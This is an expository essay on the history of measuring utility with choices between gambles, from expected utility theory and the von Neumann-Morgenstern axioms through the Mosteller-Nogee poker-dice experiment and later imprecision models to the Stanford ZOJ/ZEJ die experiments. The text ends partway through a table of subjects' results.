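# Measuring Utility by Choices Between Gambles, from Mosteller and Nogee to Farquhar's Survey

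## How gambles can measure utility

Expected utility theory models choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance, such as whether to buy a lottery ticket, insure a house or undergo surgery. A person's utility function, u, assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. The value of an option is its expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Someone who fits the theory always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, so it should be possible to infer u from their choices. Psychologists, statisticians, philosophers and management scientists have tried to do this with real people since 1948.

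The notation [x, p, y] stands for a gamble that yields outcome x with probability p and outcome y otherwise. For example, [$1,000, 0.6, $500] pays $1,000 with probability 0.6 and $500 with probability 0.4.

### Utility before anyone measured it

The theory is some two centuries older than the experiments. Seventeenth-century mathematicians took the fair price of a gamble to be its expected payoff. Christiaan Huygens considered a game in which one player hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other, and the second player picks a hand. He valued the game at five shillings. In *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, Moscati describes the game that upset this rule, using the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer's version from 1728. A coin pays one écu if tails comes up on the first toss, two if tails first comes up on the second, four on the third, and double again for each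 further toss. Every possible toss adds half an écu to the expected payoff, so the expected payoff is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play.

Cramer answered that people value money by the use they can make of it, so 100 million gives more satisfaction than 10 million, but not ten times as much. If the value of a sum is its square root, the game is worth just under three écus. Daniel Bernoulli published a theory built on the same idea in 1738, but used a logarithm instead of a square root. Both men chose curves that looked reasonable, without measuring anybody's utility.

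When economists began to study utility seriously, in the 1870s, they wanted to measure more than the order of a person's preferences, but they had no way to do it. Nobody can observe utility directly, and ordinary choices between sure things reveal very little about it. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, but so do 100, 2 and 1, and no further choice among the three drinks can tell the two sets of numbers apart, because the choices fix only the order. In the early twentieth century, as Moscati relates in *Measuring Utility*, economists came to treat utility as just a convenient index of a person's ranking.

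If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, a person who maximizes expected utility will never accept a fair bet, yet people do gamble. Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of the late nineteenth century, concluded that utility maximization did not explain risky choices. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage later called this step unnecessary, in a passage that Starmer (2004) quotes in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*. Marshall could have given up the assumption of diminishing marginal utility instead. By the early 1940s, few economists supported expected utility theory.

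### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The revival came from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), in which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived utility from preferences between gambles. They listed conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some function u.

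Textbooks now usually state three axioms. Ordering means that the person can compare any two gambles and that the comparisons are transitive, so a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in preference, some probability p makes the person indifferent between B and the gamble [A, p, C]. Independence means that a component common to two gambles does not affect the choice between them.

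Independence is the least obvious of the three, and the economist Paul Samuelson gave the classic argument for it in 1952. A person chooses between two options before a coin is tossed. On tails, both options give the same prize s. On heads, the first gives q and the second gives r. The choice makes no difference on tails, so the person can ignore tails and choose according to whether q is better than r. Because the person never receives both s and q, s cannot spoil or improve q the way one dish might spoil or improve another at the same meal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated independence explicitly. According to Fishburn and Wakker (1995), the omission caused great confusion until Edmond Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952.

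For anyone who means to run an experiment, it helps to restate the axioms as demands on the person in the laboratory. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, does this. The person must have a definite preference, or a definite indifference, between any two gambles, however complicated, and must give the same answer when the same pair comes up again. He must understand the stated probabilities correctly, awkward ones included, and must not inflate or shrink them in his own mind. And he must get no pleasure or pain from gambling itself, only from what the gamble pays. (Where nobody knows the objective probabilities, the person's own degrees of belief have to take their place, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already worked out in the 1920s how choices might reveal both beliefs and utilities.)

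### A worked calibration

Continuity supplies the measuring procedure. Take three sums of money, $500, $600 and $1,000, and look for the probability p at which a person is indifferent between $600 for sure and the gamble [$1,000, p, $500]. Suppose the answer is 0.6. If the theory holds, the two options have the same expected utility:

u($600) = 0.6 × u($1,000) + 0.4 × u($500).

If we set u($500) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1, then u($600) = 0.6. Repeating the question for $700, $800 and so on gives more points on the utility curve.

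The choice of 0 and 1 looks like cheating, but it is harmless. Rearranging the equation gives

0.6 = [u($600) − u($500)] / [u($1,000) − u($500)].

The probability that the person names is therefore a ratio of two utility differences, which must be the same whatever numbers are assigned to the two end points. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change the ratio. Any other change to the numbers will misrepresent the person's preferences for some gamble. The table shows one permitted change and one forbidden one.

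| | u | v = 20u + 10 | w = u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| $600 | 0.6 | 22 | 0.36 |
| $1,000 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Expected value for [$1,000, 0.6, $500] | 0.6 | 22 | 0.6 |

All three functions put the sums of money in the same order, so choices between sure things can't distinguish them. The gamble does distinguish w from u and v. Under u and v it is exactly as good as $600, which matches the person's answer, but under w it is better than $600, which contradicts it.

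A scale like this, on which only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, is called an interval scale. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is another example. We can meaningfully compare the rise from 10 to 20 degrees with the rise from 20 to 25, but we can't call 20 degrees twice as hot as 10, because that ratio changes with the scale. In the example, the step in utility from $500 to $600 is one and a half times the step from $600 to $1,000, both under u (0.6 against 0.4) and under v (12 against 8). The axioms concern preferences between gambles, not intensity of feeling, and Moscati notes that decision theorists have not agreed on whether such a ratio also measures how much more intensely the person wants the first step than the second.

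The calibration is accurate only if its assumptions hold. If the person treats a stated probability of 0.6 as 0.5, the experimenter records a utility of 0.6 for $600 when the true utility is 0.5. If the person enjoys gambling, a lower probability will make the gamble as attractive as the sure $600, and the recorded utility will be too low. The experimenter can't detect either error from a single answer.

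### Certainty equivalents and attitudes to risk

A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. In the example, the gamble [$1,000, 0.6, $500] has a certainty equivalent of $600 and an expected payoff of $800. The risk premium is the expected payoff minus the certainty equivalent, here $200. It is the amount the person would give up, on average, to avoid the risk.

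A positive risk premium indicates risk aversion, and within the theory it comes entirely from the shape of u. On a graph, a straight line from ($500, 0) to ($1,000, 1) reaches a height of 0.6 at $800. This person's curve reaches 0.6 at $600, so it rises steeply at first, then flattens, and runs above the line. Such a curve is concave. A person whose curve is the straight line is neutral to risk, with a certainty equivalent of $800 and a premium of zero. A convex curve grows steeper as money increases, so it runs below the line and reaches 0.6 somewhere beyond $800. A person with a convex curve is attracted to risk and has a negative premium.

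Huygens's rule is the case in which the graph of utility against amount is a straight line. This makes calculation very easy, because the utility of each amount can equal the amount itself. Fishburn (1968), in *Utility Theory*, classes the rule as a simplifying assumption rather than a common-sense principle of choice, and says an analyst should test its credibility in each case.

A utility curve can bend in different directions along its length. Friedman and Savage used this in 1948 to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets, which had looked like a contradiction since Marshall. Their curve for the utility of wealth, which they called "wiggly", has concave stretches and a convex one.

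### Friedman and Savage's test

The economist William Vickrey had already proposed, in *Measuring Marginal Utility By Reactions To Risk* (1945), using people's risky choices to recover the function behind them, partly to address questions about the distribution of income. In 1948, Friedman and Savage added a way that such measurements could disprove the theory.

An addition of this kind was necessary because the calibration above cannot fail. Whatever probability between 0 and 1 the person names, some value of u($600) will fit it. The same is true of a second question that introduces a new sum. If the person is indifferent between $1,000 for sure and [$10,000, 0.2, $500], then 1 = 0.2 × u($10,000), so u($10,000) = 5. A different probability would only have given a different value for u($10,000).

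By the third question, the utilities of $500, $600 and $10,000 are already fixed at 0, 0.6 and 5, so the experimenter can predict which gamble between $10,000 and $500 should match a sure $600. It should offer a 0.12 probability of $10,000 and otherwise pay $500, because 0.12 × 5 = 0.6. If the person is instead indifferent at a probability of 0.15, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.75 while $600 has a utility of 0.6, and no choice of zero and unit for the scale can make them equal. In that event, Friedman and Savage wrote, "the supposition that individuals seek to maximize expected utility would be contradicted".

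The prediction can also be derived without utilities. The person regards $600 as equal to a 0.6 chance of $1,000, and $1,000 as equal to a 0.2 chance of $10,000, with $500 otherwise in both cases. Replacing the $1,000 in the first gamble with the second gamble gives a 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 chance of $10,000. So the test checks whether people treat equally good outcomes as interchangeable within a gamble and combine probabilities according to the rules of probability. A failure would not show which axiom was violated, and could equally occur because the person's preferences had changed between questions.

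Frederick Mosteller, a statistician and friend of both men, was the first to use the strategy, in the poker-dice experiment that he and Philip Nogee ran at Harvard.

### Prediction and advice

Friedman and Savage wanted the theory for prediction. They hypothesized that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", without supposing that they actually do so, and held that the hypothesis should be judged only by the accuracy of its predictions. Others wanted the theory to guide people facing hard decisions. Fishburn wrote in 1968 that psychologists mainly sought to predict, statisticians and management scientists mainly to prescribe, and economists to do both.

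A psychologist treats transitivity as a prediction that a person who prefers x to y and y to z will prefer x to z, so people who do otherwise are evidence against the theory. An adviser treats it as a rule that the client would probably wish to follow. A client who breaks it has a reason to review the three judgments and revise at least one, though the theory doesn't determine which.

Friedman and Savage tried in 1952 to get from one aim to the other. They argued that people would not deliberately violate the axioms, and that this is some reason to expect that people do not flagrantly violate them in practice. Starmer objects that the conclusion also requires the premise that people rarely act against principles they accept, and that this premise needs its own evidence. The objection seems right, since many people who accept the rules of arithmetic make mistakes in long division.

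However, the adviser also needs to know how people actually choose. In the procedure that Fishburn outlines, the client first makes a few judgments that he feels fairly sure of, often about options simpler than the real ones. The analyst turns these into utilities, computes which of the real options has the highest expected utility, and concludes that the client should prefer it. The computation follows the axioms, but the analyst has to assume that the client's first judgments do too. If the client dislikes gambling itself, he will demand a higher probability of winning before he gives up the sure $600. The analyst will then overestimate the utility of $600, and all the advice calculated from that curve will be too cautious.

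## Mosteller and Nogee's poker-dice experiment, 1948 to 1951

The statistician Frederick Mosteller worked with Friedman and Savage during the war at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, which analyzed data for the US Army. In 1946 he joined Harvard's Department of Social Relations, where he helped colleagues measure pain and visual illusions. After reading von Neumann and Morgenstern, he thought it would be "worth actually trying to measure utility in real people".

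Moscati follows the planning through Mosteller's letters to Friedman and Savage, which begin in February 1948. In them, Mosteller considered telling the subjects "Try to make as much money as you can", but saw drawbacks, presumably because anyone who obeyed would only compare expected payoffs. He ran pilot sessions that year, and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in clinical psychology, joined him. They held the main experiment from February through May 1949 and published it in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Mosteller and Nogee, 1951).

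### The bets

Every subject received a dollar to gamble with at the start of each session. The experimenters showed a card with a hand of poker dice, such as 66431, and a sum of money. Subjects who took the bet won that sum if a roll of five dice beat the hand, and lost 5 cents if it did not. They could also refuse the bet and neither win nor lose anything. Hands ranked as in poker, so three of a kind beat two pairs, and two pairs beat one pair.

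Each decision was therefore a choice between the gamble [x, p, −5¢] and a sure zero, which makes this a standard-gamble method. The subjects knew the chance of beating each hand without having to work it out, and a card in front of them showed whether an offer was better or worse than fair. About half the offers were worse than fair, according to The Harvard Crimson's *'Roll' em!' Cry Soc. Rel. Guinea Pigs*, a short news report published while Mosteller was still analyzing his data.

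Mosteller and Nogee's subjects played for real money. In 1942, Friedman and the statistician Allen Wallis had criticized an earlier attempt to measure preferences because its subject chose between imaginary goods, and they insisted on actual reactions to actual stimuli. The sums were small, but no subject ever kept the dollar and sat out a session. One man made $16 in the best session. The man who followed the odds most carefully won the least over the whole experiment, which Mosteller attributed to the short run of play.

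The experimenters could find an indifference point by fixing the win and varying the odds, or by fixing the odds and varying the win. The two procedures are equivalent for anyone whose choices fit the theory. Mosteller and Nogee varied the win because they thought most people were more used to thinking about money than about probabilities. Theirs is a value equivalence method, except that the subjects never stated an amount and only accepted or refused the amounts offered.

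Accounts of the experiment disagree about how many people it measured, but the usual figures are fifteen who began and fourteen who finished. Moscati counts fifteen subjects, ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard, and says that one of the undergraduates behaved too erratically to have a utility curve. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, count fourteen who finished, nine students and the five Guardsmen. The erratic undergraduate may not explain the difference, because the original article puts him in the pilot study, on a page that Khaw, Li and Woodford (2017) reproduce in *Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias*.

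According to the same page, two students in the main experiment yielded only a short piece of curve. When the chance of winning was small, they refused every offer the experimenters could afford to make. Another subject rarely played against one hand, although he accepted offers of the same or smaller winnings against hands that were harder to beat. He said afterwards that he felt the hand was unlucky for him.

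### Indifference as an even split

Expected utility theory requires a point of exact indifference, but a subject can only accept or refuse a gamble, and it is not obvious what behavior would show indifference. Hesitation might, but it is unclear how long he would have to hesitate.

Mosteller and Nogee took their answer from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who in 1927 had studied how people compare sensations, such as the brightness of two lights. A person who sees the same pair several times may sometimes call the first light brighter and sometimes the second, because attention wanders, sensitivity varies and people make mistakes. Thurstone made use of this fluctuation by treating a light as brighter if the person called it brighter more than half the time.

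By the same reasoning, a subject who accepts a bet half the times it is offered is indifferent between playing and not playing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not allow choices to vary in this way. Mosteller and Nogee acknowledged the departure, writing that their subjects were "not so consistent about preference and indifference" as the axioms required.

The experimenters therefore offered each hand many times with different wins and plotted the percentage of acceptances against the size of the win. Their published example is a subject labeled B-I playing against the hand 55221. About a third of all rolls of five dice beat this hand, so a 10-cent win makes the bet fair. B-I accepted more often as the win rose. The indifference point is the win at which the plotted curve crosses 50 percent, which for B-I was a little more than 10 cents.

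### From acceptance rates to utilities

Let p be the probability of winning and x the win at the indifference point. Playing and not playing then have the same expected utility:

u(0) = p × u(x) + (1 − p) × u(−5¢).

Two values of u are arbitrary, and Mosteller and Nogee set u(0) = 0 and u(−5¢) = −1. The equation becomes 0 = p × u(x) − (1 − p), so

u(x) = (1 − p)/p.

The right-hand side is the odds against winning. If a hand wins one time in six, the odds are five to one against, and the win that makes a subject indifferent has a utility of 5 for him. Mosteller and Nogee therefore set the utility levels in advance by choosing the hands, and used the experiment to find the sum of money corresponding to each level. They used seven hands.

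| Chance of winning | Utility of the win at the indifference point | Win that makes the bet fair |
|---|---|---|
| 66.67% | 0.50 | 2.5¢ |
| 49.75% | 1.01 | 5¢ |
| 33.22% | 2.01 | 10¢ |
| 16.67% | 5.00 | 25¢ |
| 8.95% | 10.17 | 51¢ |
| 4.71% | 20.24 | $1.01 |
| 0.98% | 101.32 | $5.07 |

They rounded the utilities to 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 101. A subject whose utility is linear in money is indifferent at the fair win, which is 5 cents times the utility. If a subject needs more than the fair win, the curve for gains lies below that straight line, as a concave curve does. B-I needed slightly more than 10 cents to reach a utility of 2, so B-I's curve was slightly below the line at that point. Each complete curve had nine points, including the two arbitrary ones, and the experimenters joined them with straight lines.

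### Students and Guardsmen

Most of the students had concave utility curves, and most of the Guardsmen had convex ones. The students would not play at unfavorable odds, but Mosteller told The Harvard Crimson that the Guardsmen would "when the amount of money to be won gets interesting to them". He thought a dollar meant more to the Guardsmen than to the students.

Five Guardsmen are too few to conclude much about soldiers or income. Mosteller and Nogee also tested subjects four or five at a time, and Davidson and colleagues cite their remark that members of a group may have influenced one another. If the five Guardsmen played together, as seems likely from their number, this influence could partly explain the difference between them and the students.

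The labels "concave" and "convex" also leave out much of the curves' shape. Davidson and colleagues reexamined the published figures and found that all but one of the subjects were risk-averse over the smallest stakes, from a loss of 5 cents to a gain of about 4 cents. For thirteen subjects, the curve then became steeper. Most of the curves flattened again by gains of 20 to 25 cents.

### The test on two-hand bets

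The simple bets could not test the theory, because each new hand introduced a sum of money with an unknown utility. To run the kind of test Friedman and Savage had proposed, Mosteller and Nogee used "doublets", which displayed two hands at once. A roll that beat only the weaker hand paid one sum, a roll that beat both paid another, and a roll that beat neither cost 5 cents.

Suppose the hands are 66431 and 22263. A roll beats both about one time in six, beats only the weaker about one time in three, and beats neither about half the time. If the wins are a and b, the expected utility of playing is

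1/3 × u(a) + 1/6 × u(b) − 1/2.

For an imaginary subject, the simple bets might give u(3¢) = 0.5 and u(12¢) = 2. For a doublet that pays 3 cents and 12 cents, the formula then gives 1/6 + 1/3 − 1/2 = 0, so he should accept it half the time. The expected payoff is a gain of half a cent, so a person who looked only at expected payoffs would always accept.

Mosteller and Nogee judged their predictions "not so good as might be hoped", though right in their general direction. They also had subjects make some choices between two gambles, and the measured utilities predicted these choices slightly better than expected payoffs did. They concluded that experiments can measure utility and that it is "not unreasonable" to think that people maximize its expected value.

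That verdict seems fair, but it is hard to say how strong the support is. Davidson and colleagues complained that the article does not specify the exact predictions. They also observed that the test used only options with an expected utility at or near zero. The theory implies that a subject is nearly indifferent between accepting and refusing such offers, and by Mosteller and Nogee's definition a nearly indifferent subject accepts about half the time. Even perfectly measured utilities would therefore often have failed to predict single choices.

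### Curved utility or distorted probabilities

Mosteller and Nogee discussed a more basic difficulty at length. The calculation of u(x) assumes that the subject weighs each chance of winning at its true probability. If he does not, the equation has two unknowns, the utility of the win and the probability as the subject feels it, and a single indifference point can't determine both.

If a hand wins one time in three and a student is indifferent at a win of 12 cents, then on Mosteller and Nogee's assumption u(12¢) = 2. A linear utility would be 12/5 = 2.4, so the student's curve is concave. If his utility is instead linear, he must be treating the odds against winning as 2.4 to 1, and so a probability of 0.33 as 1/3.4, or about 0.29. Similarly, a Guardsman who is indifferent at 8 cents either has a convex utility curve or treats 0.33 as 5/13, about 0.38.

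Both accounts fit the simple bets perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not separate them, because each additional hand adds one indifference point but also one unknown, which is a utility on the first account and a probability on the second. To separate them, an experimenter has to combine the same sums of money with different probabilities. The doublets did this to some extent, but their results were too imprecise to show which account was right.

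Other experiments suggested that the distortion was real. In 1948 the psychologists Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta published a study in which people bid for uncertain prizes, and concluded that people overvalue small probabilities and undervalue large ones. Davidson and colleagues report that Preston and Baratta's subjects treated a probability of 0.25 as 0.195. A year later, Richard Griffith's study of betting suggested the same pattern.

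However, Preston and Baratta calculated that figure by assuming that utility is linear in money, whereas Mosteller and Nogee calculated utilities by assuming true probabilities. This may be why their results don't agree. Mosteller and Nogee seem to have found that a probability of 0.25 felt like at least 0.25.

Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's doctoral students, took up the question in his dissertation and in a series of papers from 1953 on. He reported that people prefer some probabilities to others when they bet, and warned that this had "serious implications for the utility curves of Mosteller and Nogee" and for the whole method of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Davidson and colleagues could not tell whether a preference for particular probabilities was more than a distortion of them, or whether Edwards could establish it without first knowing his subjects' utilities. To avoid the problem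 in their own work at Stanford, they based every gamble on a single event that the subject demonstrably treated as an even chance.

### The reception among economists

The article appeared while economists were arguing over whether to accept expected utility theory. Friedman and Savage wrote in 1952 that the results justified "mild optimism". Over the next two years, Harry Markowitz, Armen Alchian, Robert Strotz and Jacob Marschak also cited them as evidence for the theory. Critics, including Daniel Ellsberg and Maurice Allais, the French economist who led the opposition, replied that the results were inconclusive, or that behavior in a game for nickels revealed little about decisions that matter.

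Moscati thinks the experiment still helped expected utility theory, because it showed that the theory makes predictions an experiment could refute, which was not true of Allais's alternative at the time, and it did not refute them. The critics have the stronger case on the evidence itself. Rough predictions about offers close to indifference, based on utilities that might really reflect distorted probabilities, do little to confirm a theory. But supporters could fairly say that nobody had yet produced better measurements.

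### What a gradual acceptance curve implies

Mosteller and Nogee used each acceptance curve to find a single point. The economists who built probabilistic models of choice in the 1950s and early 1960s were interested in the rest of the curve, which has recently become important again.

Gradual curves are common. *The Physics of Preference* (2023) examines five datasets in which people chose repeatedly between a gamble and various sure sums. In each dataset, between 73 and 98 percent of participants had an "imprecision interval", a range of sums over which they sometimes took the gamble and sometimes the sure sum.

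Khaw and colleagues point out that no utility function can produce such a curve. Someone who maximizes expected utility refuses every offer below the indifference point and accepts every offer above it, so the graph should be a single vertical step. The usual remedy is to assume that people value gambles exactly as the theory says but make random errors. On that view, the errors smooth the step into a curve, and the shape of u still explains the attitude to risk.

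Khaw and colleagues doubt the second half of this, because small bets require an implausible amount of curvature. They illustrate the problem with B-I's indifference point, describing his bet as a payment of 5 cents for an even chance of a prize. The actual terms were different but also broke even at 10 cents. On the terms they describe, B-I will not risk losing 5 cents unless he stands to gain more than 5.5. If he feels this way at every level of wealth, the utility of an extra cent must fall by at least 9 percent for every additional 10.5 cents he owns. This decline compounds so quickly that he would have to refuse an even chance of losing 84 cents or gaining any sum, however large. The economist Matthew Rabin had made this argument in general form in 2000. It depends on B-I feeling the same way at every level of wealth, and Mosteller and Nogee never offered him a bet with so large a prize.

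Khaw, Li and Woodford (2020), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, offer one explanation for both the gradual curve and the caution. They argue that people who judge a gamble by intuition use a rough sense of magnitude rather than exact sums of money. This sense is like the one people use to estimate the number of dots in a picture without counting. It works with ratios, so 10 and 20 feel as far apart as 100 and 200, and it varies randomly from one occasion to the next.

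In the model, a person who sees a sum x forms an impression drawn from a normal distribution with mean log x and variance ν². Because the impression is unreliable, the sensible course is to correct it toward the sums that usually come up. If the logarithms of those sums have variance σ², the best correction keeps only a fraction of any difference between impressions:

β = σ²/(σ² + ν²).

Now let the person choose between the gamble [x, p, 0] and a sure sum c, aiming only for the highest expected payoff. His estimates of the two sums are closer together than the sums themselves. The ratio x/c typically feels like (x/c) raised to the power β, so he takes the gamble half the time when

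x/c = (1/p)^(1/β).

With no noise, β is 1, and a sure $10 matches an even chance of $20, which is a fair bet. If β is 0.8, the ratio of the prize to the sure amount rises from 2 to about 2.38, so he needs an even chance of nearly $24. He looks risk-averse although his utility is linear and he gives the probability its true value. The ratio does not depend on the size of the stakes, so he looks just as cautious in bets for pennies, where a smooth utility function implies almost no risk aversion.

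This is a third possible explanation for B-I, besides a concave utility curve and distorted probabilities. Unlike the other two, it predicts that people whose choices are more random, and whose acceptance curves therefore rise more gradually, will also be more risk-averse. There is no reason to expect this if random errors merely blur an exact valuation.

To test the prediction, Khaw and colleagues reused Mosteller and Nogee's procedure of presenting the same choices many times in random order. Subjects who chose more randomly tended to be more risk-averse, and Garcia and colleagues replicated this result in 2018. They also linked both traits to a separate measure of how imprecisely each subject perceived numbers. Gerhardt and colleagues found that giving people an extra mental task made them more cautious.

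The simple model does not explain the Guardsmen's choices. It can make people look risk-averse over gains but never risk-seeking, and most of the Guardsmen accepted odds that were worse than fair. It also implies that multiplying all the stakes by the same number leaves the attitude to risk unchanged. But Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, asked people what they would pay for a gamble and found that the size of the stakes affected the relative size of the risk premium and even its sign. They explain this pattern too by imprecise perception, in a fuller version of the model.

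Bedi, de Hollander and Ruff (2025) apply the same idea to probabilities, tracing their distortion to noise near the ends of the scale. A probability cannot be less than 0 or more than 1, so errors near either end tend to push a person's estimate toward the middle. Small probabilities then seem larger than they are and large ones smaller, the pattern Preston and Baratta reported in 1948. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) also attributes the distortion to the way people draw inferences from imperfect mental representations. If these accounts are right, distorted probabilities and fluctuating choices have a common source, and an experimenter who records only the 50 percent point discards the evidence needed to separate them from utility.

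## The Stanford experiments, 1953 to 1959

Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes, two philosophers at Stanford University, began planning a utility experiment in November 1953, hoping to improve on Mosteller and Nogee's results. Moscati relates that they brought in Sidney Siegel, who was finishing a doctorate in psychology, because neither of them had run an experiment before. The three tested their subjects in the spring of 1954, reported the results in 1955 and published them again in the book *Decision Making* (1957).

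Davidson and colleagues made three criticisms of the poker-dice experiment, one of which was that Mosteller and Nogee had never tested whether their numbers formed an interval scale. If four prizes, A, B, C and D, have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on an interval scale, the step from A to B must be as large as the step from C to D, and the step from A to C must be twice as large. Each of these statements implies something about how the person will choose between gambles, so an experimenter can test it. Mosteller and Nogee's formula gives every prize a number whether or not the statements are true. Davidson and colleagues argued that the slopes of the resulting curve can't be meaningfully compared until someone verifies a representative sample of such statements.

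Another criticism was that when people choose between accepting and refusing a bet, any liking or dislike for gambling itself can distort the measured utilities. If both options are gambles, such feelings apply to both and should mostly cancel out.

Their third criticism was that Mosteller and Nogee had to assume that subjects take stated probabilities at face value.

### An event as likely as not

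To measure utility without that assumption about probabilities, Davidson and colleagues drew on Frank Ramsey's proposal to start from a single event that the person treats as exactly as likely to happen as not.

Let [x, E, y] stand for a gamble that pays x if event E happens and y otherwise. The experimenter offers a choice between [13¢, E, −7¢] and [−7¢, E, 13¢]. A subject who thinks E more likely than not will take the first gamble, and one who thinks it less likely will take the second. If he is indifferent, and remains so when the experimenter changes the sums, he must regard E as exactly as likely as not. To infer this, the experimenter needs to know that the subject prefers one sum to the other, but not the utility of either.

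Such an event was hard to find. In the pilot studies, Davidson and colleagues tried the toss of a coin, odd and even numbers on a die, and whether two coins matched. Each time, most subjects preferred to bet on one outcome. The experimenters then had a die made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. Earlier research had found that such syllables call almost nothing to mind, so people had little reason to favor either. Siegel's wife later credited him with the idea, though Moscati found no other evidence about whose it was.

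Before measuring anyone's utility, the experimenters tested the die with about fifteen offers. For example, a subject could win 5 cents by betting correctly on ZOJ or 6 cents by betting correctly on ZEJ, and would lose 5 cents if he was wrong. All nineteen subjects passed the test by always betting on the syllable with the better terms, even when the difference was a single cent.

This event makes the measurement of utility simple. Suppose a subject is indifferent between [x, E, y] and [z, E, w], and let s be the probability he attaches to E, which is also the probability he attaches to its opposite. Then

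s × u(x) + s × u(y) = s × u(z) + s × u(w).

Dividing by s and rearranging gives

u(x) − u(z) = u(w) − u(y).

If he switches from the second gamble to the first, he gets x instead of z when E happens, and y instead of w when it does not. His indifference means that what he gains in utility in one case equals what he loses in the other. The probability has dropped out of the equation. (The tradeoff method, a much later invention, also works by equating differences in utility.)

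### Six equally spaced amounts

Davidson and colleagues set u(−4¢) = −1 and u(6¢) = 1. They then looked for four more amounts, c, d, f and g, using each answer to build the next question.

| Amount sought | The subject is indifferent between | So | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | [6¢, E, c] and a sure loss of 4¢ | 1 + u(c) = −2 | −3 |
| d | [d, E, c] and [6¢, E, −4¢] | u(d) − 3 = 0 | 3 |
| f | [d, E, f] and [6¢, E, c] | 3 + u(f) = −2 | −5 |
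| g | [g, E, f] and [6¢, E, −4¢] | u(g) − 5 = 0 | 5 |

The six amounts run from f, the largest loss, to g, the largest gain, and each is two units of utility above the one before. Someone who cares only about expected payoffs will place them ten cents apart, at −24, −14, −4, 6, 16 and 26 cents.

Almost any set of answers to these four questions will produce a utility curve, so the answers can't refute the theory. Further questions test it. The subject's answer about c established that the step from −4 to 6 cents equals the step from c to −4. His answer about d established that the step from c to −4 equals the step from 6 to d, and his answer about f established that the step from 6 to d equals the step from f to c. The step from −4 to 6 must then equal the step from f to c, although he has never compared the two, so he should be indifferent between [6¢, E, f] and [−4¢, E, c]. If he is not,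 no interval scale fits his choices.

Once the experimenters had found g, they could make three more consistency checks of this kind, comparing [g, E, f] with [d, E, c], [g, E, c] with [d, E, −4¢], and [g, E, −4¢] with [d, E, 6¢]. The theory implies five other indifferences among the six amounts, but the experimenters did not test them because each involves a sure outcome, and a subject with a taste for gambling might not have been indifferent.

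### Why the method gives bounds

Mosteller and Nogee's subjects sometimes accepted and sometimes refused the same gamble, so the experimenters could use the point at which a subject did each equally often. The Stanford subjects almost always made the same choice when a pair of gambles was repeated, so the experimenters could find only the cent at which a subject's choice switched. Davidson and colleagues thought the subjects were this consistent mainly because the gambles were so simple, and partly because one cent was a large step relative to the stakes.

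Subject 1, for example, chose a sure loss of 4 cents over [6¢, E, −11¢], but chose [6¢, E, −10¢] over the sure loss. The value of c that would make him indifferent must therefore lie between −11 and −10 cents. The experimenters had to search for d twice, once with each figure. The search with a possible loss of 11 cents gave the upper bound for d, 12 cents, because a larger loss takes a larger win to offset it. The search with a possible loss of 10 cents gave the lower bound, 11 cents.

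The search for f used the bounds for both c and d. In a worked example with the same figures as Subject 1's, Davidson and colleagues offered a choice between [12¢, E, x] and [6¢, E, −11¢]. The subject chose the first gamble when x was −16¢, refused it at −20¢ and −18¢, and chose it again at −17¢, so the lower bound for f was −18¢. Subject 1's upper bound for f was −15¢, and his bounds for g were 14¢ and 18¢. The gap between his bounds had grown from one cent at c to four cents at g. Uncertainty can build up this way whenever an experimenter uses earlier answers as outcomes in later questions, which is called chaining.

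The consistency checks also used bounds. For the first check, the experimenters searched for c again using f, and the new bounds had to enclose the old ones. When they did not, the experimenters suspected the original question about c, the only one of the four with a sure outcome, because a subject who liked gambling would have accepted too large a possible loss there. The experimenters moved c by one cent, found d and f again, and repeated the check. About a third of the subjects needed this correction, and one needed it twice. For these subjects, passing the first check is weak evidence of consistency, because the experimenters had adjusted c until the check succeeded. The three later checks do not have this weakness, although wide bounds made them easier to pass.

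### What the students' curves looked like

The subjects were male students who had answered an advertisement for dull work at a dollar an hour. When the students arrived to staple papers, the experimenters told them that someone had canceled an appointment and that they could gamble with their two hours' wages instead. Anyone who lost all $2 early would have to staple without pay for the remaining time. Only one student declined. The experimenters had privately promised the student employment service that no subject would average less than $2 a session, and could keep the promise by adding gambles that paid something on every outcome.

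In the pilot studies, runs of good or bad luck had changed people's choices, and when a syllable came up three times in a row, people temporarily thought it less likely to come up again. Davidson and colleagues therefore rotated three dice with different syllables, and had subjects make all the choices that measured utility before the dice were thrown for any of them. The choices still committed subjects to real gains and losses.

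Fifteen of the nineteen subjects passed every check. Of the other four, two disliked gambling with their pay and would have preferred stapling. The remaining two were tense, asked for advice and said they were unsystematic. The table gives the bounds for three of the successful subjects.

| | Utility −5 | Utility −3 | Utility 3 | Utility 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | −24¢ | −14¢ | 16¢ | 26¢ |
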